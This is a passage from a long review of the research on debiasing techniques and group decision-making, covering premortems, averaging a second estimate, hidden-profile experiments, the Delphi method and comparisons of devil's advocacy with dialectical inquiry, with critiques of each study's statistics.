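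This conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. First, Wong's p-values are one-tailed, so they count only chance results in the predicted direction and are half the size of the usual two-tailed values. The null results show this, since a t-statistic of 0.73 is reported with a p-value of 0.23, where a two-tailed test would give about 0.47. On a two-tailed test, the three significant effects have p-values of about 0.053, 0.076 and 0.079, all just above the conventional 0.05. A one-tailed test is defensible when the researcher has predicted the direction, as Wong had. Second, ten such comparisons without any correction will fairly often produce a false positive.

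The other reason is that the prompt moved people by similar amounts after high and low scores. It lowered the chance of using the supplier again by 5.3 points after a high score, which Wong counts as a success, and raised it by 5.9 points after a low score, which Wong counts as a failure. For service and delivery, the shift was also larger after the low score. The contrast between high and low anchors mostly reflects which results happened to meet a threshold.

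The prompt looks more effective in the table than in Wong's account. With the prompt, the gap between people who had seen an 8 and people who had seen a 2 shrank on every measure, from 13.4 points to 2.3 for the chance of using the supplier again and from 1.63 to 0.99 for cost, the quality that the old score rated. Ratings moved down after the high score and up after the low one, so the prompt did not simply make people more negative. But the formal test of whether the techniques changed the pull of the anchor, which combined this prompt with another technique, was significant only for the chance of using the supplier again. The best reading is that the prompt modestly weakened the pull of both high and low scores, but the groups of roughly 70 people were too small to establish this.

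In both the car and the supplier experiments, people argued against a figure that was not their own. Wong points out that in a real company, the manager doing the appraisal may also have given last year's score, and may be reluctant to explain why it was wrong. An earlier study cited by Wong, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2020), found that two reasons were enough to reduce anchoring in employee appraisals.

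### Averaging in a second guess

In another approach, people make a second estimate that disagrees with their first and average the two. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) called this dialectical bootstrapping. Participants estimated quantities such as the year of a historical event. They then assumed that their first answer was wrong, thought of reasons why, decided whether those reasons suggested it was too high or too low, and made a new estimate. Fasolo and colleagues report that averaging the two made individual estimates significantly more accurate.

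The arithmetic shows why the second estimate has to be an opposed one. Suppose that, over many questions, a person's two estimates both have the same bias b and the same random scatter, with standard deviation s. Let r be the correlation between their scatter, so that r = 1 means that the second estimate always goes wrong in the same way as the first. The expected squared error of a single estimate is b² + s². For the average of the two it is:

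b² + s²(1 + r)/2

If the random scatter in a person's estimates has a standard deviation (s) of 20, it adds 400 to the expected squared error of a single estimate. Someone who just guesses again will mostly repeat the earlier reasoning, so the errors in the two guesses might have a correlation (r) of 0.9. Averaging the guesses then reduces the 400 only to 380. If thinking of objections lowers the correlation to 0.3, averaging reduces it to 260.

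A forced second estimate may be so much worse than the first that averaging the two increases the error. Suppose the first estimate has a scatter of 20 and the second is independent of it (r = 0) but has a scatter of 40. The scatter part of the average's error is then (400 + 1,600)/4 = 500, compared with 400 for the first estimate alone. With independent errors and equal bias, the second estimate helps as long as its scatter is less than about 1.7 times that of the first. A person who knows something about the subject will usually meet this condition, but a person who is inventing wild alternatives may not.

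This technique requires less of people than the others do, because they don't have to judge whether their own objections are good or change their minds, and someone else can average their estimates. However, it works only for numbers, so it can't be used for a decision such as whether to invade.

### Writing the objections or reading them

When people argue against themselves, they can use only the arguments they are able and willing to think of. An experiment on discredited information shows how much this may limit the technique. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, gave 366 people a report of a study, with two case histories, which suggested that firefighters who take risks do better at their job. The researchers then told the participants that all of it was invented. Even so, 251 people still leaned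 towards the invented finding, when their opinions should have returned to where they started.

Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that risk-taking makes no difference. The 251 had started at about 4.0, risen to about 5.7 after the report, and fallen only to about 5.3 after hearing that it was false. The researchers then divided them at random into four groups. One group filled in an unrelated questionnaire and stayed at 5.25. Another wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, with one example provided, and fell to 4.78. A third read three ready-made arguments for the opposite view and went all the way back, to 3.87. The last group read a short explanation of the bias, with a warning, and fell to 4.73.

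Compared with the unrelated questionnaire, writing one's own arguments had an effect of d = 0.43 and reading supplied ones d = 1.36. Writing removed a little over 40% of the error that had survived the retraction, but its p-value of 0.017 only just met the threshold the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. Writing also did no better than the general explanation of the bias, which took participants much less effort. This result is somewhat at odds with the weak effects of warnings in the older experiments, although this warning named the particular error and came straight after people had made it.

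The difference between 0.43 and 1.36 is weaker support for having somebody else do the criticising than it looks, because the experiment changed two things at once. The supplied arguments came from another person, and the researchers had also picked them, so they were presumably better than what most people come up with in a few minutes. Siebert and Siebert suggest that some participants may not have made the effort, or may have found arguments hard to think of, but they measured neither. To separate the two explanations, one group of participants could read arguments that another group had written.

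Another difficulty is that supplied arguments persuade people whether or not the arguments are true. In this experiment the evidence was invented, so people were right to return to their starting point. If the original report had been sound, the same three arguments might have talked people out of a correct belief just as well, and the experiment had no condition to check this. It also used a topic on which few people have strong views, and the correction came within minutes.

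### How many objections to ask for

In most of the experiments where self-criticism helped, researchers asked participants for one to three objections. Koriat and colleagues also asked people for as many reasons as they could find, but nobody gave more than four of any one kind for a question. Sanna and colleagues, who reported that self-criticism backfired, asked for ten.

These experiments suggest asking people for two or three good objections and no more. This takes little effort, but the evidence for it is weak, because Sanna's results are under suspicion and the other experiments asked for far fewer than ten objections.

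### The premortem

The premortem applies the same idea to a plan, usually with a whole team. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007, and Collins sets out the steps in *The premortem*. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally withhold out of politeness or for political reasons. They take turns reading out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete. The manager then goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

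A premortem differs from an instruction to consider the opposite in two ways. Participants assume that the plan has failed, so nobody has to argue about whether it is good. Everyone is also asked to find faults, so doing it well does not seem disloyal. Klein gives the example of a military project to build software for planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in earlier discussions pointed out that the algorithms would run badly on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

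Advocates of the method often say that it brings a gain of 30%. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, they found that people who imagine that an event has certainly happened produce about 30% more reasons for it than people who consider that it may happen. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good, but later articles describe the result as a gain in accuracy. Klein's 2007 article says that this kind of imagining "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, an article about clinics, reports a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. If the extra reasons are far-fetched, they don't help people predict what will go wrong.

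The first controlled test of the premortem itself was by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins in 2010. As Collins summarises it, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, in one of five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Confidence rose again after they thought of solutions, and rose most in the premortem group.

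Neither the fall in the students' confidence nor the later rise shows whether their judgement improved, because the plan was hypothetical and there was no right level of confidence to compare theirs with. If the plan was good, the premortem made them wrongly doubtful. Their confidence may have risen later because they had repaired the plan, or only because they felt better for having an answer to each problem. Comparing the premortem with a list of cons is still informative, because participants look for faults in both tasks but treat failure as certain only in the premortem.

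Veinott later ran a smaller experiment on the same question with Keysor and Wojtyna (*Premortem*, 2020). They had 53 students assess a university's plan to respond to a security breach by making everyone change their email password. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed from the unrelated-task group, with a larger fall in confidence (d = 0.81). So the difference came from imagining failure rather than from imagining the future in general. With another 43 students, the researchers found no difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, though a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

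The best evidence on whether a premortem finds real problems comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers spent 45 minutes looking for risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the risks that had struck the historical project on which the exercise was based, and which its planners had missed.

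Checking a team's list against what went wrong comes close to measuring accuracy, and few other studies in this area have tried it. But the 101 participants worked in only about 17 to 25 teams, a small sample for comparing two methods. Brainstorming is also a weak comparison, because it does not direct anyone to look for faults. A team told to list everything that could go wrong might have done as well.

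There is also a little evidence on performance. When 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the standard military planning process, the teams committed fewer fouls with the premortem and took no longer to plan. Other research is sparse. In 2015, five years after the flu experiment, *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* reported finding no empirical evidence on whether premortems reduce overconfidence.

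EFCOG, an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It concluded that the technique was far better at bringing out risks. However, EFCOG was judging a practice that its own members had already adopted, and premortems are designed to produce long lists of risks.

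Teams do not always act on the problems they list. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held a premortem early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team listed 17.8 separate reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. One of the main worries was that the games were too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines. Most teams thought of solutions to such problems, but few revised their plans to make the game simpler.

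## Experiments on whether group discussion corrects or magnifies errors

A devil's advocate usually joins a meeting that would have taken place anyway. The advocate has little left to fix if the group already corrects its members' mistakes, and may only undo harm that the discussion caused if talking makes those mistakes worse. Psychologists have compared groups with people working alone on most of the classic errors, and whether groups do better depends heavily on the kind of problem.

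### From individual opinions to a group decision

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, explained much of this variation with simple arithmetic. They used a model by the psychologist J. H. Davis, in which a rule turns the members' first opinions into one group decision. The best-supported rule is that the majority wins, and it fits best where nobody can prove an answer right, as with questions of taste, politics or ethics.

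Suppose that 60% of people get a question right, and that groups of five form at random and follow their majority. A group is right when three, four or five of its members are:

P(group right) = 10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%

If only 40% of people are right, the same calculation gives 32%, and the group does worse than its average member. Majority rule exaggerates whatever most people already think, especially in larger groups. With eleven members, 60% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 25%. Kerr and colleagues compare this to the American presidential election in which a 6-point gap between Clinton and Bush among voters became a 37-point gap in the electoral college.

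Some answers are easier to defend than others. Someone who has solved an arithmetic puzzle can usually show the others why the solution works, so one correct member may be enough. Psychologists call this rule "truth wins", under which a group fails only if every member fails. About one person in ten came near the right answer to the taxi problem. On a problem that hard, three people who each have a 10% chance of solving it will succeed 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time if truth wins. Under majority rule, at least two of the three would have to be right at the start, which happens only about 3% of the time.

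A correct minority can win only if the others recognise that its argument is good, and they may not. Kerr and colleagues give the example of Galileo, who could show evidence of moons circling Jupiter, but whose inquisitors thought it obvious that everything circled the earth. If a mistaken principle seems obvious to everyone, a single member who voices it can lead the rest of the group to the wrong answer. Shared principles can also sway a group for good reasons. Criminal juries that start evenly split acquit about four times as often as they convict, probably because jurors accept that the prosecution has to prove its case.

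Whether a group magnifies or reduces a bias depends on how many members favour each verdict to begin with, as well as on the decision rule. Suppose hostile newspaper coverage makes jurors 10 percentage points more likely to convict. In a close case, it might raise the share who favour conviction from 45% to 55%. Groups of five deciding by majority would convict 41% of the time without the coverage and 59% with it, so the gap would nearly double. In a weak case, where coverage raises the share from 5% to 15%, the groups would convict 0.1% and 2.7% of the time, and the gap would shrink to less than 3 points.

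In the best-known experiment in which juries seemed to correct a bias, Kaplan and Miller (1978) had mock jurors judge a re-enacted trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier if his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve, the difference disappeared. Kaplan attributed this to jurors talking mainly about the evidence, which dilutes their prejudices. But the evidence in these trials was clearly strong or weak, so jurors already leaned heavily one way, and Kerr and colleagues showed that majority rule alone would have shrunk the bias. In MacCoun's 1990 experiment, discussion seems to have had the opposite effect. The defendant's looks changed the conviction rate by 12 points among individual mock jurors and by 18 points among juries of four.

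Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals and groups on the same bias. The studies covered 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Discussion magnified the bias somewhat more often than it reduced it, but neither result was typical. Such comparisons can also mislead because a hundred people make only 25 groups of four. A bias of the same size may then be statistically significant among individuals but not among groups, which makes it look as if discussion removed the bias.

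### Problems where members can demonstrate the answer

Groups succeed most clearly on Wason's four-card puzzle. In a typical version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The right choice is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

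Only about 9% of people solve the Wason selection task alone, but in an experiment by Moshman and Geil (1998), 75% of groups of five or six solved it. If one correct member always convinced the others, only about 40% of groups that size would succeed, so some groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason well when they disagree and want to get the answer right. A member who sees why the 7 card must be turned over can also explain it in a sentence.

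The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1983, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of participants chose it.

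Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the problem to 361 students. Some answered alone, and others discussed it with one or two fellow students before giving their own answers, which did not have to match their partners'. Some students could earn $4 for the correct answer, and the others received $2 whatever they answered. The table compares the share who made the error with the shares that the two decision rules would predict from the students who worked alone.

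| | No reward for accuracy | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| After talking in pairs | 48% | 13% |
| Pairs, if truth wins | 34% | 11% |
| After talking in threes | 26% | 10% |
| Threes, if truth wins | 20% | 4% |
| Threes, if the majority wins | 62% | 25% |

Error rates in the groups of three were much lower than majority rule predicts, so students who saw the point must often have persuaded the others. The rates were still higher than truth wins predicts, so they did not always succeed. The results are also less reliable than the total of 361 suggests. There were only 13 groups of three without the reward and 16 with it, and students who had talked together tended to give the same answer, but the significance tests treated each student as independent.

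Charness and colleagues went too far in concluding that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. A critic in Overcoming Bias' *Incentives, Allies Cut Bias* objected that the students saw both options side by side. In real life, people more often judge one detailed scenario without the simpler one beside it, and then nobody in the group can point to the comparison. The economist Colin Camerer objected that, in the original problem, some people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, in which case preferring the other option is no mistake. Some of the improvement in groups may therefore come from members clarifying what the question means.

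An earlier experiment also had a different result. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) tested people alone on conjunction problems and then had them answer in groups of four. Groups that began with two correct members and two mistaken ones made the error 69% of the time, and groups whose members had all been right on their own still made it 37% of the time. Kerr and colleagues' counts of how often each starting split occurred imply that individuals made the error in about 66% of cases and groups in about 73%.

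The mistaken answer was evidently persuasive in these discussions. Overcoming Bias mentions a test in which 65% of people found the wrong argument, that Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller, more convincing than the right one. It is less clear why the students in the later experiment did so much better. One difference is that Tindale's groups gave a joint answer, whereas a student in the later experiment who saw the right answer could keep it whatever the others said.

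Groups may be better at rejecting wrong answers than at finding right ones. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems where they had to discover a rule. The groups found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of the four individuals, and avoided implausible rules as well as the best one. The first result is typical. Hill's 1982 review of 50 years of research, cited by Collins in *Group deliberation*, found that groups were usually about as accurate as their second-best member.

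### Errors that most members share

The evidence on whether groups neglect base rates more than individuals do is mixed. In 1986, Argote and colleagues reported that groups relied more than individuals on the description of a particular case, and interpreted this as greater neglect of the base rate. Kerr and colleagues questioned that interpretation because relying more on a description is an improvement if the description is informative. In a 1990 experiment, Argote and colleagues varied whether people received the base rate. Groups were more likely than individuals to use it when the description was uninformative, but there was no reliable difference when the description was informative.

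Hinsz, Tindale and Nagao (2008), in *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments*, found a more consistent pattern, with groups exaggerating individuals' tendencies. When individuals neglected the base rate, groups neglected it even more. When the information about the particular case came from an inaccurate source, individuals tended to neglect that information instead, and groups did so even more. Majority rule would produce this pattern if nobody in the group could convincingly explain how to combine the base rate with the case information.

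Professional experience did not obviously help. *The Base Rate Fallacy* (Chalos, 1989) compared individual bank loan officers with loan committees. How much the officers and committees used the overall default rate depended on how representative the borrower's financial statements seemed. The committees came no closer than the individuals to the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

The evidence on framing is mixed. McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) had groups of three choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, described as either gains or losses. Kerr and colleagues examined the groups whose members disagreed at the start. With the gains wording, 10 of these 13 groups chose the certain option, including five of the six in which only one member had favoured it. With the losses wording, eight of ten chose the gamble, including six of the eight in which only one member had favoured it.

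People seem to have accepted a principle such as "take the sure gain" or "try to avoid the loss" as if it were a proof, so a lone member could win over the group by voicing the bias. This pattern largely disappeared when groups discussed the same choice over a computer network, possibly because it was harder to make an argument. However, the numbers are very small, and in a 1986 experiment by Neale and colleagues, groups were less affected by framing than individuals.

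Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more resources into a failing project because of past investment. Whyte (1993) found that past spending influenced groups more than it influenced individuals. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001), individuals and groups of three repeatedly decided how much money to allocate in a business case. Groups put more into the failing course of action than individuals did, but only after repeated decisions, so an experiment with a single decision could miss the effect. In *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing*, groups escalated when they had made the earlier investment themselves, as a board reviewing its own project usually has.

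Majority rule would explain this if most members already lean towards continuing. A member who wants to stop will also find it hard to persuade the others. Only future costs and benefits matter, but this is less intuitive than the argument that stopping would waste everything spent so far, and nobody can prove in advance that the project will fail.

Kerr and colleagues did not include anchoring among the 15 biases they reviewed, and the evidence on it is thin. In *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, Collins reports the book's conclusion that groups anchor less than individuals. This could happen if a member knows enough to reject the anchor, for example by remembering roughly how many African countries there are. If everyone has seen the wheel of fortune land on 65 and nobody knows the answer, the members cannot correct each other.

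Discussion appears to help modestly with some other errors. Kerr and colleagues found one experiment in which groups showed slightly less hindsight bias than individuals, and others in which discussion made people less likely to blame someone's behaviour on character when circumstances explained it. But discussion also tends to make people more confident, whether or not it makes them more accurate. In a 1995 study by Heath and Gonzalez, people talked with others and then made their own decisions. Charness and colleagues say that these decisions improved less than "truth wins" would predict, and that Heath and Gonzalez suspected that having to explain a choice to others makes people surer of it. A group's confidence at the end of a meeting is therefore poor evidence that the meeting improved the decision.

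### Facts that only one member holds

In all of these experiments, every member had the same information. Organisations often hold meetings because people know different things, and the hidden profile task tests whether a group can combine what its members know.

Suppose four people have to choose between two job candidates. Candidate A has eight merits and candidate B has four, all equally important. Everyone knows B's four merits, but each person knows only two of A's, and no two people know the same ones. Each person therefore sees four reasons to hire B and two to hire A, and would choose B. If they pooled everything they knew, they would see that A had eight merits to B's four.

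Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the original hidden-profile experiment in 1985, with groups of four. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when Stasser and Titus split the information so that no member could identify the best option alone. Other researchers have replicated this result several times.

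One reason is that a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any given fact they know. A merit that all four people know then comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a merit that only one person knows. On average, the group will hear about three of B's four merits (4 × 0.76 = 3.04) and between two and three of A's eight (8 × 0.3 = 2.4), so B will look better even if nobody hides anything.

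Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe two further obstacles. Groups often begin by comparing and negotiating their preferences, and in a hidden profile those preferences are wrong, so members agree on the wrong option before the useful facts come out. People are also more likely to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The fact that would change the group's mind is likely to be known to only one person and to contradict that person's own view. Other members also repeat a fact less often if only one person knew it before the discussion.

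Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help. In one version of the experiment, they gave two members of each group facts that favoured one inferior option and the other two members facts that favoured another. Only 12% of these groups found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose members all had facts favouring the same inferior option. The test was weak because members' preferences did not always follow the facts they received. Later experiments have used hidden profiles to test both devil's advocates and real disagreement, with more encouraging results.

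Simply talking for longer does not help either. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch that pooled 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Groups spent most of their time on information that everyone already had, and groups that talked more tended to share less of what only some members knew. Groups that did share such information tended to make better decisions, especially when the discussion was highly structured. These are correlations, so they do not prove that making a group share more would improve its decisions by the same amount, but they agree with the experiments.

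Telling group members who knows what may also help. Collins cites a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues in which assigning members the role of expert brought out more of the information that only they had. In the example of the two candidates, a colleague who knows that only she has read A's references has a reason to bring them up.

### Estimates before the discussion

A group can also lose information through the order in which people speak. Sunstein and Hastie (2014), in *Garbage in, garbage out*, describe cascades, in which later speakers follow earlier ones and keep what they know to themselves. They may think the others are probably right, or they may not want to look difficult. If the five people who are each right 60% of the time form their views separately and then vote, the majority is right 68% of the time. If four of them follow whoever speaks first, the group is right only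 60% of the time, and its unanimous vote makes it look far more reliable than one person.

One precaution is to have everyone write down an estimate before anyone speaks. When the question has a numerical answer, the average or median of these estimates is often accurate without any discussion. Collins's *Group decision making* recounts a 1907 case in which Francis Galton collected people's guesses of the weight of an ox, and the median was 0.8% off.

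The formula for averaging two guesses shows what more people can and cannot add. If n people share a bias b and have independent scatter with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of their average is:

b² + s²/n

If people's estimates have a bias of 20 and a scatter of 20, one person's expected squared error is 800. Averaging five people's estimates reduces this to 480, but averaging a thousand cannot bring it below 400, because they all share the same bias. To reduce the remaining error, someone has to supply a fact or an argument that the others have missed.

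In the Delphi method, people exchange estimates and reasons in anonymous rounds, which is meant to keep them from influencing each other too early. In a 2001 review by Rowe and Wright, Delphi groups did better than a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 of 14 studies, so the exchange usually adds something beyond averaging. That count doesn't measure the size of the gain, which was small in Sniezek's sales forecasts. There, Delphi reduced the error of the simple average by 2.3%, more than open discussion did.

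Sniezek's experiment also suggests that discussion can make a good independent judgement worse. In the groups that picked their best member to answer for them, the chosen person usually changed their estimate after the discussion, and those who did always moved towards the group's average. The chosen members' final estimates had 8.5% more error than their first ones. With so few groups, this could be due to chance, but it is a reason to record the first estimates as well as the revised ones.

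Independent estimates do not solve a hidden profile. If the four people choosing between candidates wrote down their preferences before the meeting, all four would write B, and the group might see no need for a discussion. To avoid this, they would also have to write down the facts behind their choices, including those that count against their own preference. Estimates may match because the answer is clear, because the members all have the same misleading part of the evidence, or because they share the same bias. In the last two cases, nobody is likely to raise an objection unprompted.

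## Experiments that assign a group a devil's advocate

When nobody in a group is likely to object, the group can assign someone to do so. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, first on individuals who read a written critique and later on groups whose members criticised one another. They usually also tested dialectical inquiry, which includes a full counter-plan. Judges have mostly rated the resulting recommendations as better. Only a few experiments compared a group's decision with a correct answer, and their results conflict.

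### From prediction tasks to business cases

Mason first tried dialectical inquiry in a company whose top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of the business. He showed that ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, could each support either camp's plan. The executives disagreed about assumptions, not about the data as they had thought. After watching a structured debate between the two positions, they drew up a new plan. Mason, Ian Mitroff and others later reported similar successes elsewhere. These field studies did not compare the method with any other, so they can't show how well the managers would have done without it.

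For controlled tests, Cosier and his colleagues often used prediction tasks. People see several clues and estimate a number that depends on them by a rule the researchers set, so every prediction has a right answer. In a 1978 experiment, 84 MBA students received advice from two sources that either roughly agreed or conflicted. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not make their predictions more accurate.

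In a companion experiment, 108 undergraduates managed a simulated shop with two products, choosing prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, each student received either an expert's plan alone, the plan with a critique, the plan with a counter-plan, or no advice. The researchers programmed three different markets. Students who received the critique made more profit than those who received the plan alone or the counter-plan in all three markets, and more than those who received no advice in two.

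In 1980, Schwenk and Cosier ran a follow-up experiment in which 96 undergraduates predicted companies' price/earnings ratios (share price divided by profit per share) from three accounting figures. The results again favoured the critique. Schwenk and Cosier suggested that two contradictory plans encourage people to choose one of them, whereas a critique makes people examine the plan's assumptions and go back to the data.

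In another 1980 experiment, Cosier found no overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. How well dialectical inquiry worked seemed to depend on the context of the decision, and the order in which people met the contexts also mattered. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of presentation affected results in prediction tasks, and questioned how earlier researchers had put both methods into practice. If people tend to follow whichever plan they read last, for example, a comparison of the methods may partly measure reading order.

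The two camps also disagreed about what they were testing. Cosier argued in 1981 that strategic planning needed controlled experiments as much as medicine did. Mitroff replied the next year that dialectical inquiry was a way for people with a stake in a problem to learn from heated debate and invent new options. A student reading two documents alone does none of this. The objection is a fair reason to doubt that the experiments tested the method, but it is not evidence that the method works.

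Researchers then moved to business cases, which are closer to managers' work. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people received a plan, a plan with a critique or a plan with a counter-plan, either in writing or on videotape, while a control group received none of these. The advice still came from outside, but by the mid-1980s researchers were asking group members to do the criticising themselves.

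Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran the best-known experiment of this type in 1986. Groups of MBA students analysed a company and recommended a strategy. In the dialectical inquiry groups, some members received the others' recommendation and its assumptions, then wrote a counter-plan that rejected those assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members criticised the recommendation instead. The remaining groups worked by consensus. Management academics rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

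Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers on a fast career track. The conflict groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups, and their members said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more, but they accepted the decisions less. The two conflict methods did not differ this time, so the advantage of dialectical inquiry among the MBA students may have been due to chance. The managers used their methods more than once, and with practice they made better decisions in less time. This happened with all three methods, including consensus, so it is not evidence that people need time to get used to conflict in particular.

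*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. This suggests that criticism helps a group use abilities its members already have. However, beating the average member is a low standard, as Hill's review showed.

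### What the judges rated

These experiments are evidence that assigned criticism leads to recommendations that experts prefer, but much weaker evidence that it reduces bias. Nobody carries out the strategies, so the judges can only assess whether the reasoning looks sound. People who have just had to defend their assumptions will probably state them more fully and argue for them better, which may improve their ratings even if the recommended strategy would not make more money.

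The experiments also did not measure the errors that the procedures are meant to correct. A group could rely heavily on last year's sales figure, be far too sure of its forecast, and still receive a high rating for a clear and well-argued report. A 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey is an exception. It measured whether 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement between members was more effective than devil's advocacy at preventing this bias.

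Business games rely less on judges because a computer calculates how a company fares over several rounds. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two such experiments, one with final-year undergraduates and one with experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry gave companies a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it, which contradicts the earlier findings. The results depend on what the game's programmers chose to reward, but participants did have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions.

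### What the reviews found

By the late 1980s, researchers disagreed about what the experiments showed as a whole. Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the argument by combining the results statistically in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. He found neither method better than the other, and his conclusions differed from those of an earlier review of the same studies.

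Schwenk's larger meta-analysis, published in 1990, is still the usual reference. It found that devil's advocacy beat the expert approach, in which people get one recommendation and no criticism of it. Dialectical inquiry did not beat the expert approach on ill-structured tasks, where people have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. But devil's advocacy did not reliably beat dialectical inquiry.

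These findings may seem inconsistent, but they can easily occur together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that devil's advocacy beats the expert approach by 0.30 standard deviations and dialectical inquiry beats it by 0.15, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.12 (roughly, how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value). Researchers usually treat a result as reliable when it is about two standard errors from zero. Devil's advocacy passes at 0.30/0.12 = 2.5, and dialectical inquiry fails at 0.15/0.12 = 1.25. The difference between the two methods is 0.15. If the estimates are independent, its standard error is:

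√(0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.17

The difference is therefore less than one standard error from zero. Results like these would justify some confidence in devil's advocacy, but not the conclusion that it is the better method.

The expert approach is also a weak comparison, because someone who reads a plan and a critique has read more about the problem than someone who reads only the plan, and has probably spent more time on it. A fairer comparison would give those who read only the plan a second document, as long as the critique, that discusses the plan without attacking it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe Schwenk's result as a finding about individuals who encounter a devil's advocate, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a group in which one colleague plays that part in front of the others.

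Group experiments also need many participants, because each group provides only one decision. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two conflict methods using 25 groups, which they also divided by how complex their members' thinking was. That left about six groups for each combination, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference.

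Fjermestad reviewed 52 studies and found that case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. He points out that leaders play a clear role in the field studies but are missing from the experiments, which have mostly used students. It also seems to matter whether people take part in the debate or only read its results.

These differences could explain the split. Executives know their company well enough to construct a serious counter-plan, and their chief executive can insist that they do it properly. A student who receives a counter-plan about an unfamiliar company may just find it confusing. But the field studies were also much less demanding tests of the method. Its supporters ran many of them and asked whether it had helped the managers, without comparing it with a devil's advocate. A field study that found both methods equally useful would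 not contradict the experiments.

### Costs in time and goodwill

The lower acceptance of decisions in conflict groups matters because managers who have attacked a plan, or seen colleagues attack their own plan, may put less effort into carrying it out. The laboratory groups broke up at the end of the experiments, so the results can't show whether a slightly better plan makes up for less enthusiasm.

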